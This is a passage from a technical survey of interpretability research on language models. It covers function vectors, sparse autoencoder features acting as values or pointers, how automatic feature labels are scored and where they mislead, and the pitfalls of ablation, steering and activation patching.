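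They also tested whether the vector just makes a certain set of words more likely. The vector for naming capitals favours words such as "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", and the antonym vector favours "lesser", "counterpart" and "wrong". But a new vector built to favour the same 100 top tokens as the antonym vector reached only 4.8% accuracy, compared with 48.2% for the original.

Nadaf (2026) repeated this kind of comparison in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, using 12 tasks and six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each vector was the average activation with examples minus the average without them. Unlike Todd and colleagues, Nadaf found that the vectors favoured no coherent set of words, even when they steered with over 90% accuracy. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, the vector worked although the correct answer could not be read directly from the unsteered model's activations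 at any layer. A small trained network could still find the answer in five of those ten, so only the other five are good evidence that the vector starts something new instead of strengthening an answer already there.

### Adding two operations

Todd and colleagues also tried to build a vector for one operation from vectors for others. Take the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". Copying the first item gives Italy, naming the capital of the first gives Rome, and copying the last gives France. If choosing an item and transforming it are separate parts of the vector, then

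(capital of last) = (capital of first) + (copy last) − (copy first)

and the result should make the model answer "Paris". For GPT-J, the results varied a great deal by task:

| Task on the last item | Ten examples in the prompt | Vector taken from examples of the task | Vector built by adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Capitalize | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Put into the past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
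| Give the antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| Translate into French | 45% | 16% | 6% |

For capitals, the built vector did better than real examples. It hardly worked for antonyms and French, even though the individual operations do work as function vectors, so the failure seems to lie in combining them. The evidence supports combining operations by addition for some pairs, but not as a general rule.

### What a single vector leaves out

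Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, argue that a task vector acts like a single example that blends all the real ones. In the simplified transformers they analysed, learning from one example means multiplying the input by a rank-one matrix, which turns every input into a multiple of one fixed direction. Suppose such a matrix W turns x into y and y into x. Then x and y both lie along the fixed direction, so y = c·x for some number c. Applying W to y gives c²·x, which must equal x, so c is 1 or −1. One example can therefore teach a two-way mapping only if y equals x or −x.

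A test on Llama-7B used prompts that mix a task with its reverse, such as "a → A, B → b". Task vectors for each half alone were right 91% and 99% of the time. On the mixture, the vector scored 55%, while the model scored 100% when given the ten examples the vector came from. The vector produced the right letter but often the wrong case. The exceptions were copying (98%) and antonyms (73%), which fits the theory if models store opposites roughly as x and −x. A single vector can thus fail to represent a rule as simple as "switch the case", even when the model can follow that rule from examples.

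Function vectors also carry information about the prompt's language and format. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted vectors for seven relations, including antonyms, from English prompts, French or Spanish prompts, and multiple-choice questions. For the same relation, vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly at right angles. When they steered Llama 3.1 70B to give the opposite of "salty", the vector from English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French prompts raised the probability of the beginnings of French words for "sweet", and the vector from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 percentage points.

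They then chose a different set of heads, whose outputs were similar for the same relation in every format. Vectors from these heads, which they call concept vectors, raised "sweet" by 49, 54 and 35 points when taken from the three formats. Concept vectors generally had weaker effects than function vectors when the format matched, but more consistent effects when it didn't. In all four models they studied, the top five heads of each kind did not overlap. So the heads that represent a relation most consistently are not the ones that do most to make the model apply it.

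### Splitting a task vector into features

In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) connected this work with SAEs, mainly in Gemma 1 2B, a small open model. For each of 23 tasks, they averaged the residual stream on the arrow tokens at layer 12 and tried to express the average as a sum of SAE features.

Passing the task vector through the SAE activated more than 10 features on average. Most had nothing to do with the task, and the rebuilt vector had a noticeably weaker effect, partly because a task vector mixes activations from many prompts and may not resemble anything the SAE was trained on. Searching directly for a few feature strengths that rebuild the vector well also failed.

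Their solution, called task vector cleaning, drops the goal of rebuilding the vector and asks which features preserve its effect:

1. Start from the strengths θ that the SAE assigns to the task vector.
2. Build a vector from θ and add it on the arrow in prompts without examples, such as "hot →".
3. Adjust θ to lower the following loss, and repeat until the number of active features stops changing.

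loss = −log(probability of the correct answer) + λ Σᵢ |θᵢ|

The second term is a sparsity penalty like the one in SAE training. In tests on Gemma 1, Gemma 2 and Phi-3 models, cleaning removed 50% to 80% of the active features while keeping most of the vector's effect, and the cleaned vector sometimes worked better than the original. Because the method selects features for their ability to steer, where they are active in ordinary text is more independent evidence than their steering effect. In "hot and cold", for example, a feature for antonyms is active on "and", just before the opposite appears.

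Kharlapenko and colleagues call these execution features. They traced which earlier features influenced the execution features and found a second group, detection features, which activate once an example of the task is complete.

| | Execution features | Detection features |
|---|---|---|
| Where they are active in "hot → cold" | on the arrow | on "cold" |
| Share of total activity on arrows | 89.8% | 0% |
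| Share of total activity on outputs | 6.5% | 96.8% |
| Best layer for steering | 12 | 11 |

Ablating a task's strongest detection feature substantially weakened its strongest execution feature, even with attention patterns held fixed. This supports the view that the model detects the relation in the examples, and attention and MLPs then use that information to activate the feature for carrying it out. The link was weak for two tasks, naming a person's profession and putting a verb into its "-ing" form.

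Most execution features improved only one task when used for steering, but the translation tasks shared a general translation feature and needed another for the language. Some function vectors can be added together in a similar way.

An execution feature comes closer to a functional concept than most of the features discussed so far, because it is active for one relation across many different words. But it doesn't do the whole task. Recovering 60% of the model's performance took about 500 nodes, each a feature on one type of token, and the search covered only layers 10 to 17. Like the addition feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, an execution feature may mark which operation to apply while many other features apply it.

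### Values and pointers

In programming, a variable can hold a value, such as the number 7, or a pointer, which gives the location of a value. A program that follows a pointer can use the same instructions whatever the value is. Some evidence suggests that language models do something similar. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes how tokens for an object's state, such as "coffee" or "beer", carry an address that identifies the character and object they belong to. Later in the text, the model uses a matching pointer to fetch the right state. When the researchers swapped the addresses and the information stored with them, but not the pointer, the model fetched the other state. In *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), researchers removed the item that a pointer referred to, and the model used the item's position in the prompt instead.

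What some SAE features represent also seems to change with the text. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features of Gemma 2 2B that are active on more than 10% of tokens. One pair at layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Steering towards one feature of the pair pushed the model's continuation towards the topic that feature had marked in that text. A language model judge found 4.3% of continuations unclear when it compared them with examples from the same text, but 71.1% when the examples came from other texts. Sun and colleagues suggest that these features work as registers for whatever topic is current, though they can't rule out a general meaning that nobody has recognised.

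Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) made the distinction systematic in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. They call a feature value-like if it is tied to the same information in every context. For example, a feature for Paris is relevant whether a prompt asks for the capital of France or compares tourist destinations. A pointer-like feature is tied to the same operation, such as copying, while the context supplies what the operation applies to.

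They studied Gemma-2-2B after layer 12, using three kinds of SAE with about 65,000 features each, and chose tasks that depend to different degrees on the prompt:

| Task | Example | Source of the answer | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | A random word sequence begins again, and the answer is the word that followed it the first time | The prompt | Pointer-like |
| Word content | "produce" and "smell" together mean "find" | The prompt | Pointer-like |
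| Invented rules | "Every storpist is a" → "stopin" | The prompt | Pointer-like |
| Translation | "apple" → "Apfel", after other translations | The prompt for the task, training for the word | Mixed |
| City and country | "The city of Paris is located in the country of" → "France" | Training | Value-like |

For each of the first four tasks, they kept the features that were active at the last token of at least 90% of the prompts. The features also had to be active on at least 90% of the questions in at least 90% of the prompt families (groups with the same examples or rules). This left between 4 and 78 features per task and SAE. Some features were kept for more than one task. For example, in the SAE that keeps only the K largest strengths, four of the five features for literal copying were also among the nine for word content.

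Ablating these features together hurt performance on the tasks far more than ablating random sets of other features matched for number, frequency and strength. The table shows results for the same SAE on prompts that the model normally answers correctly, so accuracy starts at 100%.

| Task | Features removed | Accuracy without them | Accuracy without a matched random set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
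| Word content | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Invented rules | 22 | 47.1% | 95.7% |
| Translation | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% |

The drop in accuracy depended on the type of SAE. With the standard ReLU type, removing the five copying features cut accuracy only to 95.7%, compared with 98.3% for random sets. All of these tests removed whole sets, so they don't show that each feature matters. The selection also checked that a feature is active when the operation is needed, but not that it is inactive elsewhere, so some of the shared features might track something else that all these prompts have in common, such as the need to give an answer now.

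### Removing one feature in many contexts

To see what single features do, Hoang and colleagues developed Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA). They took up to 64 contexts in which a feature is active and ran the model twice on each, once with the activation as rebuilt by the SAE and once with the same rebuilt activation minus the feature. The effect in context c is the difference in logits:

Δ(c) = logits without the feature − logits with the feature

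Both runs contain the same reconstruction error, so it can't explain the difference by itself. Δ(c) has one entry for every token in the vocabulary, and FEGA tests whether it points the same way in different contexts. The main measure is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of contexts, which is 1 if all effects have the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. To count as having one steady direction, a feature needs an average of at least 0.8 and must pass some further checks. If the feature fails, FEGA looks for other patterns, such as effects that point in opposite directions along one line or vary within a few dimensions.

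Removing a feature always changes the activation at layer 12 along the same direction, the feature's own. The later layers then combine this change with everything else in the prompt, so the effect on the logits can vary. A copying feature has to work this way. Suppose that a later layer raises the logit of whichever word the prompt calls for, by an amount equal to the copying feature's strength, and that this strength is 4. In a vocabulary of "apple", "car" and "find", removing the feature has these effects:

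- If the word to copy is "apple", Δ = (−4, 0, 0).
- If it is "car", Δ = (0, −4, 0).

The cosine similarity between the two is 0, although the feature did the same thing both times. Its function stays the same if we describe it as "supports the word that the model should copy", and changes only if we describe it by the specific words it supports.

A real feature may also have an effect that is the same in every context, such as making punctuation less likely. If this shared part has length a, the changing part has length b, and all the parts are at right angles to each other, the cosine similarity between the feature's effects in two contexts is a²/(a² + b²). This similarity reaches 0.8 only when a is at least twice b. A pointer-like feature with a steady direction would therefore mainly affect something other than the choice of word.

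### How steady the effects were

The table combines the three SAEs for the pointer-like features and lists them separately for the value-like ones.

| Features | Number | No definable geometry | Diffuse | A few dimensions | One steady direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-like, all SAEs | 239 | 159 | 74 | 3 | 3 |
| Value-like, ReLU | 7,715 | 4,760 | 1,860 | 1,078 | 5 |
| Value-like, TopK | 1,167 | 441 | 277 | 424 | 14 |
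| Value-like, Matryoshka | 1,750 | 759 | 452 | 530 | 6 |

"No definable geometry" means the effects fitted none of the patterns, even loosely. "Diffuse" means the effects spread over many directions. The 239 pointer-like cases include 57 from the mixed translation task. A feature selected for several tasks counts once for each.

The pointer-like results match the copying example's prediction, but a feature that merely disrupts the later layers differently in every prompt would look just as diffuse. The geometry is therefore compatible with a constant function but is not evidence for one. A more direct test would measure each feature's effect on the word the prompt calls for and check whether that effect stays the same as the word changes.

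Steady directions were also rare among value-like features, at most 1.2% in any SAE, about the same as the 1.3% for pointer-like ones. The two groups differ in the share of features with effects in a few dimensions, which is 14% to 36% for value-like features and about 1% for pointer-like ones. Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing a feature for France might make "Japan" more likely in one sentence and a different language more likely in another.

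The value-like group is also loosely defined. The researchers selected features that help swap one city's country for another's, which in the ReLU SAE gave 12,900 features, a fifth of the dictionary. Many of them probably have little to do with countries. Over 5,000 had measurable effects in too few contexts to test, so the table starts from 7,715.

Hoang and colleagues conclude that fixed steering vectors may not be enough to control operations like copying. The evidence from function vectors is more encouraging. The antonym vector is fixed, yet it makes a model produce a different word for each input, so its effects on the logits would probably also look diffuse under FEGA. A diffuse effect makes it hard to predict which words will change, but it doesn't prevent steering towards an operation if the later layers can compute the right word. Steering is likely to be harder when one vector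 carries too little information, as with the two-way mappings that Dong and colleagues studied.

The study covers one small model, one layer and one dictionary size, with highly structured prompts, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. It also measures effects only at the output. A feature whose output effects are scattered over the vocabulary may still have a simple, consistent effect a few layers after layer 12, before the model combines it with the particular word. Hoang and colleagues propose repeating the analysis layer by layer to test this.

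## How well do written labels describe what features respond to?

A copying feature is hard to name from its effects, because it makes a different word more likely in each prompt. Most labels are instead based on the texts on which a feature is active. Because a dictionary can contain millions of features, language models read most of these texts and write the labels. Anyone who searches a dictionary for "addition" or "bug in code" is searching these labels, which are less reliable for functional concepts than their scores suggest.

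### How a label gets its score

The usual procedure has three steps:

1. Run a large amount of text through the model and save short passages in which the feature is active, with the active tokens marked. Many studies use mostly the passages with the strongest activity.
2. Show some of these passages to a language model and ask for a short description.
3. Give the description to a second language model, the judge, and ask it to predict where the feature is active in new passages.

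Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran this procedure at scale on two open models and introduced five ways to do the third step that take less compute. In detection, a common version, the judge picks out the passages on which the feature is active from a mixture. In fuzzing, the judge decides whether the marks in a passage are on the right tokens. A judge that guesses at random would score 50% on either.

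A label used to predict when a feature is active is a classifier. Its recall is the share of active passages that fit the label, which is the feature's specificity. Its precision is the share of fitting passages on which the feature is active, which is the feature's sensitivity. EleutherAI, which publishes open-source labelling tools, warns that such scores tend to favour recall and that randomly chosen inactive passages test precision only weakly.

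Suppose a feature is active only on additions written in digits, and its label is "arithmetic". If 1% of random inactive passages contain arithmetic, a judge that applies the label perfectly gets all the active passages right and 99% of the inactive ones, for an average score of 99.5%. If the inactive passages are subtractions and long divisions instead, the same label scores 50%.

Labels can score highly even when the SAE isn't fully trained. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared trained SAEs with versions in which some components kept random values. The average label score was 0.87 for the partly random versions and 0.90 for the trained ones.

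### Specificity, sensitivity and strength

Templeton and colleagues measured the specificity of four features in Claude 3 Sonnet. They took about 1,000 activations of each feature and asked Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, to rate how well the feature's label fitted the text at each one. A score of 0 meant the label was irrelevant to the passage, 1 that it was only vaguely related or fitted some other part, 2 that it fitted the marked text loosely, and 3 that it identified the marked text cleanly.

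Strong activations fitted the labels very well, but weak ones fitted less well. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. The researchers suggest that the model might use activation strength to represent confidence, or to separate central examples from related ideas. Alternatively, the dictionary might be imperfect or blurred by interference, or the label might be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at low strength. The poorer fit doesn't worry them much, because the strongest activations affect the model most.

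The researchers chose these four features because they were easy to label. The rubric would have been a poor test of the addition feature, because the labels "plus sign", "arithmetic" and "adding two numbers" would probably all deserve a 3 on "36 + 59 =".

Sensitivity was harder to measure because it requires an unbiased sample of texts that contain the concept, which is difficult to generate. As a basic check, Templeton and colleagues ran the model on the first sentence of the Golden Gate Bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and the bridge feature was the most active on average in every language they show. They did not run a comparable check for abstract concepts.

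Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, found a way to do this for thousands of features by leaving out the label. They showed a language model 15 passages that activated a feature, asked it to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of these activated the feature. They tested features from an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B, and 1,347 of those tested had a label score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Dissimilar passages do not explain these failures. When people compared 62 new passages that had failed to activate a feature with passages that had activated it, they rated 79% "indistinguishable", against 83% for passages that did activate the feature.

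Most features did well, but average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in dictionaries of a million. The researchers included only features that are fairly common and respond to short passages, which excluded 79% of the sample in the largest dictionaries.

This method can also fail to distinguish a feature for a function from a feature for a symbol that appears with it. If all 15 passages contain sums like "3 + 4", the new ones will too, so a feature for the plus sign and a feature for addition would both get a perfect score.

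### Why top examples mislead for an operation

To tell whether a feature responds to the plus sign, the topic of arithmetic or the act of adding, a researcher needs texts that combine the three in different ways. Each can be present or absent, so there are eight possible combinations.

| Text | Plus sign? | About arithmetic? | Two numbers to add? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "36 + 59 =" | yes | yes | yes |
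| "Pupils often write + when they mean ×" | yes | yes | no |
| "Dinner for 2 adults + 3 children, so a table for" | yes | no | yes |
| "She writes programs in C++" | yes | no | no |
| "The sum of thirty-six and fifty-nine is" | no | yes | yes |
| "To divide 84 by 7, first" | no | yes | no |
| A citation of volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960, just before the year | no | no | yes |
| "The ferry leaves at noon" | no | no | no |

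The examples that activate a feature most strongly come almost entirely from the first row, and random inactive passages come almost entirely from the last. All three labels make the same correct predictions on those two rows, so they all get a perfect score. If a test draws equally on all eight rows and the feature responds to the plus sign, the label "plus sign" is right every time, while "adding two numbers" is right on four rows, which is no better than guessing.

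Many of the "reasoning features" that Ma and colleagues examined in 2026 are better described by surface cues, such as openers like "Let's break down" or the formal style of "We are given". None of the 248 features passed the second of their two tests, in which Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each feature tracked and then tried to find counterexamples to the "reasoning" label. A counterexample was either a text without reasoning that brought the feature above half its maximum strength, or a paraphrase of real reasoning that left it below a twentieth of that maximum.

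With up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind, the model could probably find a few exceptions to a good label too. The test shows that "reasoning" is wrong as a strict description, but it doesn't measure how often the label would mislead on ordinary text.

### Labels for 200 sums

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, August 2026) tested automatic labels on a calculation with a known mechanism. Grouping and naming the features of an attribution graph by hand takes a researcher one to two hours. Patel, Zhang and Hu gave this job to GPT-5 mini, which wrote a description of each transcoder feature in a graph of Gemma 2 2B, using five passages and the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses. It then sorted the descriptions into named groups.

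On 15 graphs that people had already annotated, the automatic groups scored at least as well as the human ones. When the groups were of similar size, a judge picked out the feature that belonged to a group from ten candidates 81% to 83% of the time for the automatic groups and 67% of the time for the human groups.

Patel and colleagues then ran the procedure on about 200 addition prompts with two- and three-digit numbers, and a language model sorted the resulting group names.

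| What the name describes | Number of names | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Surface tokens, such as "plus sign" | 1,228 | 65% |
| A number to output | 542 | 29% |
| Something else | 103 | 5% |
| A mechanism of arithmetic | 12 | 1% |

For 60 + 90, the groups included "year digits", "digits and currency" and "plus as 'at least'". On 20 of these graphs, the judge still picked the right feature out of ten options 87% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Patel and colleagues conclude that the scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals anything about the computation. "Digits and currency" may describe some passages well, but it doesn't help explain how the model gets 150.

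It is less clear whether the labels missed a mechanism that was present. The known mechanism, which uses lookup features for pairs of digits, was found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Gemma writes its answers digit by digit, so it starts 114 + 405 by producing "5", and a feature for the last digit of the sum may matter little at that point. The instructions may also have discouraged the right names. They told GPT-5 mini to avoid jargon and to dissolve groups that describe the shape of a token, and a name like "numbers ending in 9" comes close to describing a token's shape. Even so, five passages seem unlikely to reveal a lookup feature. Ameisen and colleagues recognised such features in Haiku by running 10,000 sums, not by reading top examples.

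### Where automatic labelling breaks down

If a label is poor, either the labelling model missed a pattern or the feature has no clear pattern to find. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a tool for telling these cases apart and tried it on all 16,384 features of an SAE trained on layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B. Each feature came with 20 passages, five from each quarter of its range of activation strengths, and labels from three language models. Each label had three automatic scores.

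Three researchers with SAE experience worked separately for about two hours each. They compared pairs of similar features, then judged whether the labels fit, then identified what was wrong with the labels that didn't. Classifiers trained on each expert's judgments sorted the remaining features. The table shows the totals.

| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
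| Noisy: no common pattern in the passages | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
| Label misses a surface pattern, such as a word ending | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Label misses a context, such as a topic or tone | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Two features split one concept arbitrarily | 57 | 18 | 42 |

Classifiers produced nearly all of the numbers in these totals, in which about half the labels are good and most of the others fail because of the feature. If the totals are right, better labelling would not help much. Each expert put only 85 to 106 features into a final category by hand, and 18% to 24% of those were noisy, about half the share in the totals. The hand-judged features were not a random sample, so neither share is a reliable estimate.

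Kim and colleagues checked the categories against 233 features that one of them had judged at greater length with help from Claude Opus 4.8. The experts' judgments had an average F1 score of 0.60 to 0.65 across the five categories, and the classifiers' had only 0.23 to 0.29, partly because the 233 features include many hard cases. A rule based only on the automatic scores recognised just 10% of the noisy features and called 58% of them well explained.

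Some failures show up only when features are compared. One feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. Each feature's label could still accurately describe its passages.

"Noisy" also means only that an expert saw no pattern in 20 passages, and a feature for an operation could easily be active in passages with no visible pattern. Haiku's lookup feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 was active in an astronomical table, a column of costs and a journal citation. Someone who saw only these excerpts could reasonably call it noisy. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that features defined by their output may need a category of their own.

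### One label, many features

A label can also be accurate without distinguishing its feature from others. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined 722 features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that experts had labelled by hand. There were only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other feature. The experts labelled 101 features "plural nouns", but their notes show that some of these were active mainly in algebra or in scientific text, while others predicted particular words such as "are".

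The collection concentrates on grammar, so the rate may be lower across a whole dictionary. Features in different layers may also reasonably share a label if later layers still hold the same information. But the problem is serious for arithmetic. All of Haiku's lookup features could carry the label "addition", and a test with random inactive passages would give them all high scores.

McCann proposes a discrimination score but does not test it with a judge. For each feature g whose activity overlaps most with that of a feature f, the judge sees one text on which only f is active and one on which only g is active, and chooses which better fits f's label. The score is the share of correct answers. If f responds to adding numbers ending in 6 and 9, and g to adding numbers ending in 6 and 8, the texts might be "36 + 59" and "36 + 58". The label "addition" fits both texts equally well and scores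 about 0.5, while "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" could score 1.

Close counterexamples can also improve a label. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) tested labels on sentences that do not activate a feature but closely resemble those that do, and found that existing methods produce labels that are too broad. Their method refines a label over several rounds and allows it several components, since one feature may respond to more than one thing. For example, the label "addition" might be narrowed to "sums written in digits".

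In *SAEVerbalizer* (August 2026), Meng, Guo and colleagues label features without using example texts. They insert a feature's direction into a language model and train the model's later layers to describe it in words. They argue that labels based on observed behaviour tend to be superficial. The labels this method produces still need the same tests, because a fluent description can be just as wrong.

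### Labels as hypotheses

Few researchers treat automatic labels as final. Lamsiyah and colleagues call a description a hypothesis about a feature's behaviour, and a hypothesis can be useful before anyone has confirmed it. Patel and colleagues use labels in this way. For questions such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas", their procedure found a group of features for the unstated middle step, here Texas, in 97 of 100 prompts. They then confirmed the finding by suppressing those groups, which lowered the probability of the right answer, and amplifying them, which raised it.

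They also labelled graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia sentences and had a language model pick ten for people to read. Two were interesting. In one, the prompt described a highway that "begins to follow the North", and Gemma's next word was "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water, and the model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River". A small graph costs 3 to 6 cents, so a search like this is worthwhile even if most labels are rough.

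If a search for "addition" returns a feature for plus signs, later tests can expose the mistake. But if the feature that does the adding is labeled "digits and currency", the search will miss it and nobody will test it. So labels are much better evidence that a model has a candidate feature for an operation than that it has none.

For a label that names a function, a convincing set of tests would include the following:

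- **A precise prediction.** "Active on the last token before the answer whenever the text calls for adding two numbers" can fail in ways that "addition" cannot.
- **All eight combinations.** Each row of the table above needs many texts, written or collected without looking at the feature's activity.
- **Separate results for specificity and sensitivity**, at each level of strength. A single score can hide a feature that is silent on half the sums.
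- **New notation.** The texts should include word problems, code and other languages. If the feature stays silent on some of these, the label should become narrower.
- **Rival labels and neighbouring features.** "Plus sign" and "arithmetic" should do clearly worse than the proposed label on the same texts, and the label should fit the feature better than it fits similar ones.
- **A random baseline.** If features from a partly random dictionary pass about as often, the tests are too easy.

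## What does changing a feature show about its role?

Examples of when a feature is active cannot show whether the model uses it, because an activation may hold information that no later layer uses for the answer. Anthropic described a simple case in May 2026. A model, asked for the colour of grass in one word, answered "Green". Two transcoder features for green were active on the same token. The examples that activated them most strongly were similar, as were the tokens they promoted. Suppressing one feature changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

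Steering and ablation are stronger evidence than examples because the researcher sets the feature's strength. On ordinary text, a feature for green is active alongside many other things that could be producing the answer. Ideally, only the feature would differ between two runs, but it is hard to change nothing else, and the rest of the model may respond in ways it never would on ordinary text.

### Keeping the reconstruction error

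The simplest way to ablate a feature is to pass the activation through the SAE, set one strength to zero, and give the decoder's output to the next layer. This changes more than the feature, because an SAE never rebuilds an activation exactly. The original activation is

h = b + Dz + e

where z and D are again the feature strengths and directions, b is the decoder's constant list, and e is the error, meaning everything the SAE failed to rebuild. If the edit turns z into z′ and the model continues from b + Dz′, the model loses e as well. Adding e back gives the edit that Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend, known as the error-preserving edit:

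h′ = b + Dz′ + e = h + D(z′ − z)

Suppose that h is (3, 1), b is zero, and the only active feature has direction (1, 0) and strength 2.8. The rebuilt activation is (2.8, 0), so the error e is (0.2, 1). Suppose also that the answer depends only on the second entry. Ablating the feature without keeping the error gives (0, 0), which changes the answer even though the feature has no effect on the second entry. Ablating it while keeping the error gives (0.2, 1), and the answer stays the same. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the error made up as much as 35% of the variance, so dropping it could remove a considerable part of the activation.

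Studies differ on whether to add the reconstruction error e back after changing a feature. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) adds it back, following Templeton and colleagues. The formula in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) uses only the decoder's output, so the effects it produces include any caused by dropping e. A null edit, which runs the model on the rebuilt activation without changing any feature's strength, measures the effect of dropping e separately.

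Keeping the error also has a drawback. In the example, 0.2 of the first entry remains after the ablation. If the concept lies along that axis, about 7% of it is still available to later layers. An ablation that has no effect may therefore have been incomplete. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that the edited activation may still be one the model would never produce by itself.

### Strengths the model never reaches

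That risk grows with the size of the edit, and researchers often need large ones. Templeton and colleagues, for example, clamped the addition feature to five times its maximum. Even the suppressions in Claude 3.5 Haiku fall outside the natural range, because they set features to the negative of their normal strength, and a feature's strength is never naturally negative.

Clamping a feature far above its normal strength can produce effects that the feature never has on real text, because neurons in later layers have thresholds. Suppose that a later neuron computes ReLU(s − 6), where s is the feature's strength, and that s never exceeds 4 on real text. The neuron then never responds to the feature on real text. Clamping s to 20 makes the neuron output 14, and any effect this has on the answer comes through a connection that plays no part in the model's normal processing.

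Adding a feature can also shrink the rest of the activation, because the model rescales activations to roughly the same length before each component. If an activation has length 5 and a researcher adds a vector of length 12 at a right angle to it, the new length is 13. Rescaling then shrinks the original activation to 5/13 of its size, or 38%. The model may therefore seem to follow the feature partly because the edit has weakened the influence of the rest of the prompt.

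The damage from steering is visible in the output. Arad and colleagues steered with a feature for hair in an open Gemma 2 model. At a moderate strength, the model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair, and at a high strength, it wrote "hair" over and over. In *AxBench*, a benchmark for steering methods, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found that with every method they tried, stronger steering made responses follow instructions less well. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled" damage to the model.

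Replacing a feature's strength with one that occurs on another prompt avoids the most extreme values. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend this, along with comparing the edit to other edits of the same size and measuring effects on unrelated behaviour.

### An effect through a route the model never used

Copying a natural value from one run into another, called patching, can still mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how, and a version with two axes makes the geometry clear. Consider one component of a larger model, whose activation has two entries:

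- **Axis 1** is 1 if the text contains an addition and −1 if it doesn't. No later layer reads it.
- **Axis 2** would change the answer if it changed, but it is 0 on all text.

This component has no influence on the answer, which other parts of the model produce. Now a researcher tests the diagonal direction, (1, 1)/√2. A text with an addition has the activation (1, 0), which extends 1/√2 along the diagonal. A text without one has (−1, 0), which extends −1/√2. Copying the first value into the second run gives

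(−1, 0) + (1/√2 + 1/√2) × (1, 1)/√2 = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

Later layers now read 1 on axis 2, and the model answers as if the text contained an addition. The diagonal distinguishes the texts only because of axis 1 and affects the answer only because of axis 2. Patching either axis alone would not change the answer. Patching the whole activation wouldn't either, because it gives (1, 0), and later layers would still read 0 on axis 2.

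Makelov and colleagues used these comparisons to test for the illusion in GPT-2 Small. Each prompt named two people, such as Mary and John, and then repeated one name, as in "John gave a bottle of milk to", and the model had to complete it with the other name. Earlier work had found that the model relies on a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes very little to this signal. Makelov and colleagues still trained a direction in that MLP that seemed to carry the signal. They also trained one in the residual stream after layer 8. The table shows how far each patch reduced the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names, where 100% means the gap disappeared.

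| What the researchers patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the part that the relevant later components can't read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The entire activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, removing the unreadable part eliminated most of the effect, and patching everything made the model slightly more confident in the right name. The direction in the residual stream passed both tests.

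MLPs are especially prone to this. Each MLP in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its hidden activation have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. The residual stream is safer because everything that earlier layers computed for a token passes through it.

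Most of the SAEs in these studies work on the residual stream, which lowers the risk. But a feature resembles the diagonal in that its encoder reads along one direction and its decoder writes along another. If the encoder detects something that no later layer uses, and part of the decoder's direction can change the answer, steering will succeed for the wrong reason.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the cases found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction between illusory and faithful directions is artificial in their toy network, because rotating the axes turns one into the other. In GPT-2, they argue, such a rotation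 would have to mix the activations of an MLP with those of the residual stream. Whether a direction counts as illusory can therefore depend on whether one treats a model's components as natural boundaries for an explanation. On either view, a successful patch is better evidence if it holds up in the two comparisons in the table.

### A used feature whose removal changes nothing

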